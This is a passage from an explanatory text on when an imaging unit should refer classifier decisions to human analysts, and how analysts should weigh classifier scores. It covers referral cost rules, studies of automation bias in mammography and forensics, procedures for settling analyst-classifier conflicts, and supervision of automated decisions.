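Taking the cheapest option in each band costs 4,119 a month. Having analysts read everything costs 13,980, and the best rule without any analysts costs 9,420. The mixed arrangement finds about 180 of the 200 positives and raises about 46 false alarms, while analysts alone find 170 and raise 196. These totals exclude the classifier's price, so the unit gains only if the software costs less than 9,861 a month.

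If the classifier gave a calibrated probability for each image, the unit would refer those between 1.3% and 19.6% to analysts. With Chow's fixed cost of 1 and no allowance for analysts' errors, it would refer those between 1% and 80%. Allowing for errors makes the upper limit much lower because an analyst might miss a positive, and misses have a high cost. For an image with a 50% probability, the average cost is 2.5 if the unit flags it and 8.55 if an analyst reviews it.

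For the same reason, analysts can become less useful as the stakes rise. If a miss cost more than about 433, the unit should flag the whole middle band without review. This result seems to conflict with the CSIRO rubric, which counts serious consequences as a reason to keep a person involved, but it assumes that further tests reveal the truth, that an analyst's all-clear is final, and that false alarms cost little. If a miss cost 1,000, review would be worthwhile again once a false alarm cost more than about 10, as it might if the tests were themselves risky.

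### Analysts' accuracy in each band

Analysts' accuracy probably varies between bands, since images that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for people. Reviewing the middle band costs less than flagging it only if the analysts' sensitivity there is above about 35%.

The unit's existing figures rule out a sensitivity that low. Its analysts miss 30 positives a month. Even if all 30 were in the middle band, the analysts would find 76 of the 106 positives there, or 72%. If all 196 of their false alarms were also in that band, reviewing it would cost 5,880, still less than 8,970. In the other two bands, the analysts' time alone costs more than the classifier's errors, so review would raise the total cost however accurate the analysts are.

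The allocation therefore still holds, but it might not increase the number of findings. If all 30 misses were in the middle band, the mixed arrangement would miss those 30 and the 4 positives with low scores. That is 34 misses a month, 4 more than when analysts read everything.

The 72% also comes from analysts who read all 10,000 images. Analysts who read only doubtful ones may do better because they have more time for each, or worse because they no longer see ordinary images for comparison. The unit should measure their accuracy again after the new arrangement has run for a while.

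### When the unit can't price a review

A unit may be unable to say how many hours of an analyst's time a missed finding is worth. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to set the rule without that figure. The unit can limit the average loss from errors among the cases the classifier decides, then automate as many cases as that limit allows. Or it can fix the share of cases to automate and minimise the errors among them.

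Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The organisation ranks cases by the expected cost of the classifier's best decision and refers them to analysts, starting with the highest. If the cut-off falls among cases with equal expected costs, it picks at random which of them to refer. For example, if the imaging unit could review only 950 images a month, it would send a random half of the middle band to analysts and flag the other half.

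Fixing the share of cases sent to analysts can raise the total cost, because the ranking doesn't account for what analysts do with the cases they receive. A unit that insisted on 2,000 reviews a month would have 100 left after reviewing the middle band. It would use them on the high scores, where an automatic decision costs 0.50 per image on average, compared with 0.05 for the low scores. Those 100 reviews would raise the unit's total cost by about 1,400, because the analysts would clear some patients whom the classifier had correctly flagged.

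### Learning where the analyst errs

The unit's calculation uses one pair of error rates for all its analysts and images. *Learned referral* instead estimates whether the analyst would be right in each case. David Madras and colleagues proposed this in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a firmer mathematical basis in 2020.

A confidence threshold is based only on how likely the classifier is to be right. If the threshold is 80%, the classifier keeps an image it is 90% likely to get right, even if an analyst would be right 97% of the time. It refers an image it is 70% likely to get right, even if analysts do no better than chance on images of that kind. A learned rule refers the first image to an analyst and leaves the second to the classifier.

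To train such a rule, developers need the analyst's answer to each training case as well as the true one. They want to minimise the number of errors made by whoever decides each case, but that number changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag instead used a substitute measure that treats "refer" as an extra category. It rewards the software for giving a high score to the true category, and also to "refer" whenever the analyst got the case right. The trained software then refers a case if "refer" gets the highest score. They showed that optimising this substitute also minimises the number of errors, at least in principle.

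This basic version counts every error equally and ignores the cost of the analyst's time. With the unit's analysts, it would refer images with a probability between about 2% and 87%. For the three bands, this happens to match the cost calculation. If the classifier gave finer probabilities, however, it would send analysts many images that the unit would do better to flag. Anyone buying a learned rule should therefore ask which costs its developers used.

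### Tests of learned referral

Recent versions try to account for changes in an analyst's accuracy. Mou and colleagues give the software a running record of whether the expert was right on recently referred cases, so it can refer fewer cases when the expert's performance drops. In tests on everyday pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech, their method beat a standard learned rule that did not account for time.

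All three tests used simulated experts. For the pictures, Mou and colleagues based the changes in accuracy on real people who had labelled images online. Nine of them had passed the attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. In a screening service, a biopsy result may arrive weeks after the reading, so the record would be little help in judging an analyst's current accuracy.

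*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses experts that are a little closer to real people. It divides human labels for the same kind of pictures into three groups and treats each group as an expert, which answers by drawing one of its labels at random. With added noise, each expert is right only 43% to 45% of the time on average. The paper compares its learned method with a simple rule that lets the classifier label a picture if it is at least 50% confident and otherwise picks an available expert at random. The learned method sends pictures to experts who are substantially more likely to get them right than those the simple rule picks.

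A system can be highly accurate and still save analysts almost no work if it refers nearly every case to them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports tests with labels from about 2,700 online workers, in which one method referred at least 99% of the pictures to people when the pool had 20 annotators. Methods that estimated each annotator's accuracy separately worked better with large pools. A buyer should ask what share of cases a system refers, as well as how accurate it is.

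None of these three tests used practising experts. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did, but the researchers worked out the best allocation from readings the radiologists had already made. The case for learned referral in a working service is still mostly theoretical, and the unit loses little by starting with its table of costs.

### Referral when analysts are busy

An analyst's accuracy can also depend on how many cases the software refers. Kaza and colleagues handle this by making the analyst's error rates depend on the *task load*, the number of cases the analyst receives in a fixed time. Their method has three steps:

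1. For a given load, calculate what referring each case would save, using the analyst's error rates at that load. They call this saving the *referral index*.
2. Refer the cases with the highest indices until the analyst has that load.
3. Repeat for every feasible load and choose the one with the largest total saving.

It may be best to refer fewer cases to analysts than seem worth referring. Suppose the unit's analysts had 90% sensitivity when they reviewed half of the middle band but only 60% when they reviewed all of it. Reviewing all of it would cost 6,319, while reviewing half and flagging the rest would cost 6,055, so the unit would do better to leave some doubtful images to the classifier.

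Kaza and colleagues tested the method on volunteers who classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. The volunteers followed a decision tree that, used correctly, gave 87% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity. In the first experiment, they received 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in each two-minute round, and the researchers measured the error rate at each load.

In the second experiment, software handled batches of 30 objects and referred some to a new group of volunteers. It chose which objects to refer either by the referral index or by picking seven per batch at random. Across 12 batches, the index method referred between 70 and 100 objects and random choice referred 84, so the volunteers did a similar amount of work under both. The index method had a lower average cost, and the difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

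The volunteers mostly ran out of time. Each object took them about 9 to 15 seconds, and the software labelled unfinished ones at random. A simple model in which a person finishes ten objects and the rest are labelled at random came within 0.1 of the measured rates. People attribute results like this to fatigue, but the volunteers could rest between rounds to avoid it.

The test was also fairly easy, because the rival method chose objects blindly. A comparison with an ordinary confidence threshold would have shown more clearly what the index adds. The researchers also excluded 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment for completing less than 55% of their tasks, and a heavy load may affect those people most.

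A more basic problem is that the index assumes an analyst's errors are independent of the software's among cases with the same true answer. That assumption failed for radiologists and their classifier. If the analyst tends to err on the same cases as the software, the index overstates the benefit of referral.

In an earlier version of the work, *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan show that referring the least certain cases, those with scores nearest 50%, is best if positives and negatives are equally common, both kinds of error are equally bad and the person makes the best possible use of the evidence. In the imaging unit, positives are rare, and because a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the unit should flag images scored near 50% straight away.

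In the simulations, referring a constant number of cases worked almost as well as letting the number vary, provided the software still chose them by the index. A constant number also makes shifts easier to plan. However, the load varied little in those simulations, so a constant number might do worse where busy and quiet days differ more.

### Wrong probabilities and changed images

All these rules depend on the classifier's probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and referrals when those probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose the software gave each of 1,000 images a 0.5% probability of being positive, but 3% of them were positive. The unit would clear them all, which would cost 3,000, whereas reviewing them would have cost 1,547.

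The paper recommends separate thresholds for different categories. The unit can also count how many images in each band turn out to be positive, as it did for its table, instead of relying on the printed probabilities.

Counts go out of date when the images change. Suppose a new scanner produces fainter images, and 20 positives that would have received middle scores get low ones. The unit clears them without review, and its monthly cost rises from 4,119 to about 5,800. Mou and colleagues' method wouldn't help, because it assumes that only the expert changes.

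The cost rule would also respond very slowly, because reviewing the low band becomes cheaper than clearing it only when the band contains about 104 positives, more than half of the month's total. Few units would accept 103 missed findings because reviewing the images would have cost slightly more. The unit should therefore set its own limit on misses among cleared images, much like the limit on automated errors in Franc and colleagues' first alternative. Someone has to read a sample of the cleared images to enforce that limit.

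### New conditions and missing labels

A classifier divides all of its probability among the categories it learned in training, even when a patient has a condition that was absent from the training data. It may give that patient's image a low score, in which case the unit clears it. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the score doesn't measure whether the image is unfamiliar.

The unit could check how closely each image resembles the training data before applying the cost rule, and refer unfamiliar images whatever their score. If 400 low-scoring images a month failed the check, reviewing them would be worthwhile if at least 6 were positive. The check would still miss a new condition that looked like something familiar.

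Another weakness of learned referral is that it needs analysts' answers. Only 4 positives a month get low scores, so the unit would need 25 months to collect 100 of them and measure its analysts' sensitivity on such images with any precision. A separate rule for each analyst would need enough answers from each, and a new recruit would have none.

Once the rule is in use, the unit sees how its analysts perform only on the cases it refers to them. If they became much better at reading high-scoring images, the records would not show it. The unit could keep its estimates current by occasionally giving analysts images that the classifier would normally decide. Until it has enough of their answers, a single pair of error rates for each band is safer than a detailed model built on a handful of cases.

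### Partial or full automation

A better classifier might shrink the middle band so much that few images needed an analyst. At the unit's prices, a perfect classifier would save at most 4,119 a month, including 1,900 in analysts' time. If the improvement costs more than that, the unit should stay with partial automation.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to visual tasks across the US economy. In the paper's model, a firm chooses how accurate to make its software. Greater accuracy saves more labour, but each further improvement costs more than the last. For a task with two categories, using 4 times the data, 5 times the training steps and a model 20 times as large raises the share of labour saved from 80% to 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the same increase raises it from 35% to 75%.

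They use the amount of uncertainty the software removes to calculate the labour saved, assuming that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty left. They support this assumption with laboratory experiments in which people took longer to choose when there were more possibilities. The assumption is a rough approximation for image reading, because an analyst has to open and inspect the whole image even if the software has ruled out most of the possible findings.

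The researchers applied the model to 420 tasks in 263 occupations. They used a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to find out how accurately each task has to be done. The percentages below are shares of the pay for work that vision software could technically do.

| Who shares one system | Saved by partial automation | Saved by full automation | Left with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
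| The whole US economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not merely a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this when each firm builds its own system. When one system serves everybody, full automation almost completely replaces partial automation, because development costs are spread across so many users. Even in this economy-wide case, which they regard as an upper bound, the savings are less than 4% of all US pay, because most work doesn't consist of visual tasks.

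A hospital that buys its classifier from a supplier may be closer to the second row in development cost, because it shares that cost with other customers. However, the model counts only the labour that automation saves. It requires the software to reach the accuracy people normally achieve, and it assigns no value to higher accuracy or less harmful errors. In the imaging unit, full automation would cost 9,420 a month even if the software were free, more than twice as much as the mixed arrangement. False alarms in the middle band account for most of the 9,420.

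In the model by Amin and colleagues, correlation neglect is the only reason to automate fully. If people combined their own evidence with the AI's perfectly, they would always add something, and full automation would never be best. Since people don't, the unit should compare the classifier alone with the analyst in each band. The classifier alone already beats the analyst in the high band but is still far behind in the middle band.

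The unit also has to decide whether analysts should see the classifier's score on the images it refers. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, which found that showing people the AI's predictions adds little when the AI handles the cases where its confidence is high and people handle the uncertain ones. People gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI's confidence seemed high.

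## When analysts should follow the classifier's output

An analyst who sees both the image and the classifier's score has to decide how much the score should change their opinion. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines the amount, which Lange's distinction between replacing one's own reasons and weighing them together with the machine's output leaves open.

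### How much weight a score deserves

A score's *likelihood ratio* is the share of positive images that get the score divided by the share of negative images that get it. In the imaging unit, 90 of the 200 positive images (45%) and 10 of the 9,800 negative images (about 0.102%) get a high score, so the likelihood ratio of a high score is about 441.

To update an estimate, the analyst converts it to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio for the classifier's score. Suppose an analyst examines an image and estimates a 20% chance that it is positive, which is odds of 0.25. If the classifier then gives a middle score, with a ratio of 2.9, the odds become 0.72 and the probability 42%.

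| Score | Likelihood ratio | A 20% opinion becomes | Flag if the analyst's own probability is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 441 | 99% | 0.01% |
| Middle | 2.9 | 42% | 1.7% |
| Low | 0.025 | 0.6% | 67% |

The last column uses the unit's prices, which are 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm. At these prices, flagging is cheaper whenever the final probability that the image is positive is above 5/105, or 4.8%. An analyst who puts the probability at 20% before seeing the score would flag the image if working alone. They should still flag it after a high or middle score, but clear it after a low one. An analyst should flag an image with a low score only if they were at least 67% sure it was positive before seeing the score.

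If an analyst thinks an image has a 20% chance of being positive, a middle score should make them more suspicious. Of the images with middle scores, 5.6% are positive, which is nearly three times the prevalence of 2%. An analyst who averaged 5.6% with their own 20% would wrongly lower their estimate to 13%.

Analysts' own estimates must also account for prevalence. If the unit sends analysts only the middle band, in line with its cost rule, they should start from 5.6%, which already reflects the middle score, and not count that score again.

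The ratio for low scores is based on only 4 positive images a month. If there were 8, an analyst who had put the chance of a positive at 20% would lower it to 1.2% and should still clear the image, so the decision doesn't depend on an exact count.

### When the two opinions overlap

The calculation assumes that the analyst and the classifier err independently. This wasn't true of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, and it may not be true of the unit's analysts.

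Suppose 20 positive images a month look doubtful to the analysts, who give each about a 20% chance of being positive. Suppose all 4 low-scoring positives are among them, because whatever hides the finding from the analyst also hides it from the software. Then 20% of the doubtful positives get a low score, compared with 2% of all positives. If doubtful negatives get low scores as often as other negatives do, the likelihood ratio for a low score rises from 0.025 to 0.25. A low score then lowers the analyst's 20% estimate only to 5.8%, and the analyst should flag the image.

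The unit can check for this by grouping past images by both the analyst's opinion and the score, then counting the positives in each group. Some groups will contain very few positives, so the check may take a long time.

An analyst who sees the score before forming an opinion breaks the condition completely, because the opinion already takes the score into account. If a middle score correctly moved an analyst from 20% to 42% and the software then applied the ratio again, the result would be 68%. Nobody can correct this afterwards without knowing how much the score influenced the analyst, which is unknown.

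Analysts may also know facts that the classifier lacks. A patient's family history of the disease, for example, belongs in the analyst's own probability and usually doesn't change the ratio, but a fact about what causes the classifier's errors does. If the classifier gave high scores to half of all negative images that show a surgical clip, a high score on such an image would have a ratio of about 0.9. That score would barely change the analyst's probability, from 20% to 18%.

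### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

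| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the gap between the two columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

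A smaller experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, separates the two by having 10 readers judge 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on those cases slightly less often and for slightly less time when using the tool.

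The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy cases that it marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark carried a score, sometimes as low as 10 out of 100, and readers may have found a low score reassuring. Six of the ten readers flagged one normal mammogram when working alone, but only two flagged it after the tool marked three areas on it with scores of 35 or less.

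False alarms did mislead inexperienced readers in another experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

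A drop in analysts' accuracy on images the classifier gets wrong isn't enough to prove bias. Even an analyst in the imaging unit who applies Bayes' theorem perfectly will clear some low-scoring positive images that they would have flagged without the classifier, but they will also raise far fewer false alarms. An auditor has to compare these losses with the gains on other images.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system's estimate. Direct DNA sequencing requires tissue with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

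The AI made the experts more accurate on average. But in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer after it gave wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some reversals might have happened without the AI, because people's estimates vary from one attempt to the next. No expert made a second estimate unaided, so it's unclear how many.

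In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the expert's final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. They treat this as *anchoring*, giving too much weight to a piece of information because it came first. But the AI's influence could equally be sensible, since they note that moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational and that people typically move only about 30% of the way.

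These experiments all used professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four others. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that earlier studies found so much bias partly because participants had little reason to check the advice. That reason is hard to apply to the mammography results, although reading test images carries less responsibility than reading a patient's images.

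### Rejecting good advice

The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also rejected correct suggestions, misgrading about a fifth of the images for which the suggestion was right. Someone who copied every suggestion in the second set would have graded 70% of the images correctly. The least experienced radiologists graded about 62% correctly, based on the published averages.

Researchers call a general reluctance to use algorithms *algorithm aversion*. In the best-known experiments, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Swofford and Champod (2021) summarise the results in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human forecaster.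 This happened in two kinds of forecasting, and in one of them the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. People were quicker to abandon an algorithm than a person for the same mistake.

Swofford and Champod also cite work by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, who argue that people aren't averse to every algorithm, particularly before they get feedback on an algorithm's accuracy. This fits the mammography experiment, in which the system started with ten correct suggestions and nobody told the radiologists about its later errors. In a working unit, analysts eventually hear about some of the classifier's misses, and they may then trust it too little.

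The label "AI" can also make people more critical. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues gave 57 master's students eight reports each from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report ended with a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either a human expert or an AI. Students disagreed more often with the recommendations attributed to the AI, although they didn't regard it as more biased. The researchers measured agreement, so the result doesn't show whether the extra disagreement was justified. They call the study preliminary because of its student sample.

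Analysts are sometimes justified in following the classifier's output. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The researchers randomized whether the first reader was an AI or another radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. Adjusted for how often the first reader was right, the odds that the second reader decided correctly were about twice as high after an AI as after a human. Second readers corrected an AI error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the first reader was an AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't.

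They also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI and, judging by the paper's totals, none by a human first reader. Most of their corrections removed false alarms, some of which were easy to spot, such as large harmless calcium deposits. This AI raised many more false alarms than the human first readers did, and its final results were slightly less accurate despite the extra scrutiny. The experiment shows that analysts' suspicion of AI can be useful, but it doesn't show that they know when to be suspicious.

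### Six levels for forensic comparison

An organisation's procedures can influence both errors, because they determine when analysts see the output and what happens if they disagree with it. Swofford and Champod propose six levels of algorithm use for forensic examiners, with fingerprint comparison as their main example. These levels describe what an expert's reported conclusion is based on, unlike the ten general levels of automation, which describe who acts.

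| Level | When the algorithm runs | How the laboratory resolves a conflict | What the reported conclusion rests on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No algorithm | Never | No conflict can arise | The expert's opinion |
| 1. Assistance | After the expert's opinion, if the expert wants it | The expert decides | The expert's opinion |
| 2. Quality control | After the expert's opinion, always | Written procedure | The expert's opinion, supported by the algorithm |
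| 3. Informed evaluation | Before the expert's opinion, always | Written procedure | The algorithm's output, supported by the expert |
| 4. Dominated evaluation | The expert forms no opinion on the evidence | Written procedure | The algorithm's output |
| 5. Algorithm only | No expert takes part | No conflict can arise | The algorithm's output |

Most fingerprint examiners worked at Level 0 when Swofford and Champod wrote. At this level, software searches databases for similar prints, but an examiner alone judges whether two prints match.

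At Level 1, an examiner who has reached an opinion may run the algorithm as a check. If the two disagree, the examiner might ask a colleague to look, but doesn't have to. This lets examiners get used to the software, but they can ignore it whenever it contradicts them.

Level 2 removes that freedom. The algorithm's output must meet a set standard before the laboratory reports the examiner's conclusion. If it doesn't, the laboratory follows a written procedure. But the examiner has already formed an opinion by then and can't use the output to help interpret the print.

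At Level 3, the examiner sees the algorithm's output first and takes it into account. The conclusion must meet the standard for the algorithm and have the examiner's support, so the examiner's subjective judgement still affects the result.

An examiner at Level 4 only decides whether the algorithm is suitable for the evidence and makes sure staff apply it correctly. Results should vary less from one examiner to another, but a court may be reluctant to accept a result that nobody can explain. Level 5 removes the examiner, so nobody can testify about how the laboratory reached its result.

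The imaging unit's cost rule puts low and high scores at Level 5, and the unit has to choose a level for the rest. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 gives the output more influence and also shows it to the expert earlier. A unit that wants only the first change could ask analysts for an opinion first and then combine that opinion with the score using Bayes' theorem. None of the six levels describes this arrangement, which gives the classifier a lot of influence while keeping the analyst's opinion independent of the score.

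### The case for moving up a level

Swofford and Champod set seven preconditions for using an algorithm in casework:

- *Education* for examiners, lawyers and judges in probability and the logic of evidence
- *Training* for examiners in the particular algorithm
- *Protocols* that say when to use it, how to interpret the result and how to settle conflicts
- *Validation* of its accuracy on samples with known answers that resemble real cases
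- *Verification* that it performs as expected with the laboratory's own staff and procedures
- *Competency* tests that each examiner passes before using it
- *Monitoring* of the software and its users through regular tests and audits

The scientific argument for relying more on algorithms is consistency. Fingerprint examiners traditionally rely on their own judgement, with few measurements and no detailed standards, so two examiners may disagree about a poor print, and the same examiner may reach different conclusions on different days. An algorithm with known error rates would give courts a better basis for the conclusion than the examiner's word.

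There are legal and practical arguments against having examiners follow the classifier's output. If a court rules a Level 2 algorithm inadmissible, the examiner's opinion is still admissible, because the examiner formed it without the algorithm. At Level 4, the court would probably exclude the evidence along with the algorithm. Examiners also need to know much more about the software at higher levels to answer questions in court, and existing algorithms leave out some features that examiners use.

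Swofford and Champod recommend starting at Level 1 and moving up one level at a time towards a chosen target. For fingerprints, they suggest Level 2 or 3. They think Level 5 is probably impractical except for good-quality prints taken from known people. In 2017, the US Army's criminal investigation laboratory had already introduced FRStat, software that gives statistical support to fingerprint associations (Swofford and Champod, 2022, *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*).

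Much of this argument concerns what examiners and courts will accept rather than what is accurate. An imaging unit has fewer courtroom worries, and it can test its options directly by running the three-arm test twice, showing the score before the analyst gives an opinion in one run and afterward in the other.

### Do the remedies work?

The most natural remedy for automation bias is to ask for the analyst's opinion first. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains why this might help with chest X-rays. Radiologists can search the whole image in their usual way if the software shows its findings only afterwards, whereas seeing the findings from the start may change the search.

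*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a similar safeguard in fingerprint work. Examiners analyse the crime-scene mark before they see the known print that the database suggests. Otherwise they might notice a feature in the known print, which is clearer, and then persuade themselves that they can see it in the mark.

Recording an analyst's opinion before showing them the classifier's score doesn't guarantee that they will reassess the case independently. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed the grade, often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. Others changed only their confidence, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The better-supported reason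 to record the opinion first is that the Bayesian calculation requires a judgement made without the score.

Displaying the classifier's confidence made almost no difference in tests by Bartlett and McCarley and by Fügener and colleagues. An analyst who reads "5.6%" beside an image still has to know that it should make them more suspicious. Such displays are nonetheless a popular suggestion. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also recommends confidence measures, after finding that AI had led pathologists, especially young ones, to miss cancers.

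The software could instead withhold its output when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians. Wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points among those who had used decision-support tools before and by 12 points among those who hadn't. Withholding the uncertain outputs restored all 9 points for the experienced users, but only 3 of the 12 for the new users. With those outputs withheld, the new users' rate of missed findings was 13 points higher than when they worked alone. They may have taken a missing output to mean that nothing was wrong. If so, the software should show when it has withheld an output and why.

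Vaccaro and colleagues' first review found that explanations have a weak record too. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, warns that a plausible heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the software, may not show how the software reached its answer and doesn't prevent over-reliance. A highlighted area is still useful for showing an analyst where to look again.

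Warning people that an AI can be wrong takes little effort and seems to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with a biased AI, and concludes that warnings reduced the AI's influence on their decisions. The disease, the samples and the AI were all fictitious, so participants had no relevant expertise.

Correcting the software should also take no more effort than accepting its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If analysts in the imaging unit have to fill in a form to overrule the score but can accept it with one click, they will probably overrule it too rarely.

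Even the order in which software lists candidates can influence examiners. When fingerprint examiners search a database, the software returns the most similar candidates first. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes how Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled such lists in 2012 without telling the examiners, so that position no longer indicated similarity. The examiners still spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

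The fingerprint service described in *Toward better AFIS practice* is therefore considering hiding the similarity score and shuffling the list. This would remove the influence of rank, but it would also discard information, because the first candidate is normally the most similar. The examiner might also need longer to find the right print.

### A written procedure for conflicts

Without a written procedure, it may be unclear who made the decision. For *'Is your accuser me, or is it the software?'*, Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2023) interviewed analysts at a large forensic laboratory that uses software to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA, and studied court hearings about such software. The analysts sometimes described the software as only a tool and sometimes as indispensable statistical support. They also gave conflicting accounts of whether their authority was independent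 of the software or relied on it to resolve a disagreement.

Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues also cite research in three radiology departments that used AI tools. When the radiologists couldn't see how a tool had reached its answer, those in two departments ended up ignoring it. Those in the third developed ways of questioning the tool's results and took the results into account.

The imaging unit can work out in advance whether the analyst or the classifier should usually prevail when they disagree. Suppose a regulator requires analysts to read every image, the analysts' accuracy is the same in every band, and their errors are independent of the classifier's.

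| Disagreement | Images a month | Truly positive | Cheaper to follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low score, but the analyst would flag | 163 | 3 (2%) | The classifier |
| High score, but the analyst would clear | 23 | 13 or 14 (58%) | The classifier |

Following the classifier in both cases would cost about 390 a month, while following the analyst would cost about 2,150. In the middle band, the analyst's decision should prevail, because about 72% of the images they flag are positive, compared with 0.9% of those they clear.

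"The classifier wins at the extremes" is still too crude, because it treats an analyst who is 95% sure in the same way as one who is 20% sure. The unit could use this procedure instead:

1. The analyst records a probability before the software reveals the score.
2. The software shows the score and the combined probability.
3. If both probabilities fall on the same side of 4.8%, the analyst's decision stands.
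4. If they fall on opposite sides, the analyst looks at the image again. They then either accept the combined result or give a specific reason for departing from it, such as a surgical clip that may have misled the classifier.
5. If the analyst departs from it, a second analyst reads the image without seeing the score or the first opinion, and that reading settles the case.

Step 4 guards against both errors. Analysts can't dismiss a high score just because they distrust software, but they can still overrule the classifier when they have relevant information that it lacks. If analysts repeatedly give the same reason for overruling it, the unit should calculate a separate likelihood ratio for the kind of image that reason applies to.

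In Step 5, a person makes the final decision, which reduces accuracy somewhat whenever the second analyst makes the same mistake as the first. A unit that finds this happening often could keep the combined result unless both analysts give the same specific reason for overruling it.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. Whether the imaging unit benefits from the AI's influence also depends on the price of each type of error. If the AI led analysts to drop 160 false alarms and 3 true findings in a month, the unit would gain 500 at its current prices of 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss. If the price of a miss were 300, the unit would lose 100.

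## Keeping human supervision effective

The written procedure for conflicts covers only images that both an analyst and the classifier have judged. Under its cost rule, the imaging unit lets the classifier clear 8,000 low-scoring images a month and flag 100 high-scoring ones without an analyst. If the classifier starts making more mistakes on those images, a supervisor has to notice and stop it. Supervision means monitoring automated work with the information and power to correct it.

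A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and act before patients are harmed. Appointing someone as supervisor doesn't give her these abilities. In the example of the new scanner, fainter images led the classifier to clear positives that analysts would otherwise have seen. The unit's named supervisor gets a monthly report of how many images fell into each band, but the totals look normal, so she notices nothing. If another hospital warned her about the scanner, she would still need to know which images came from it. If only the supplier can change the threshold, and the supplier takes two weeks to reply, the classifier clears about 3,700 more images in the meantime.

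### Bainbridge's ironies

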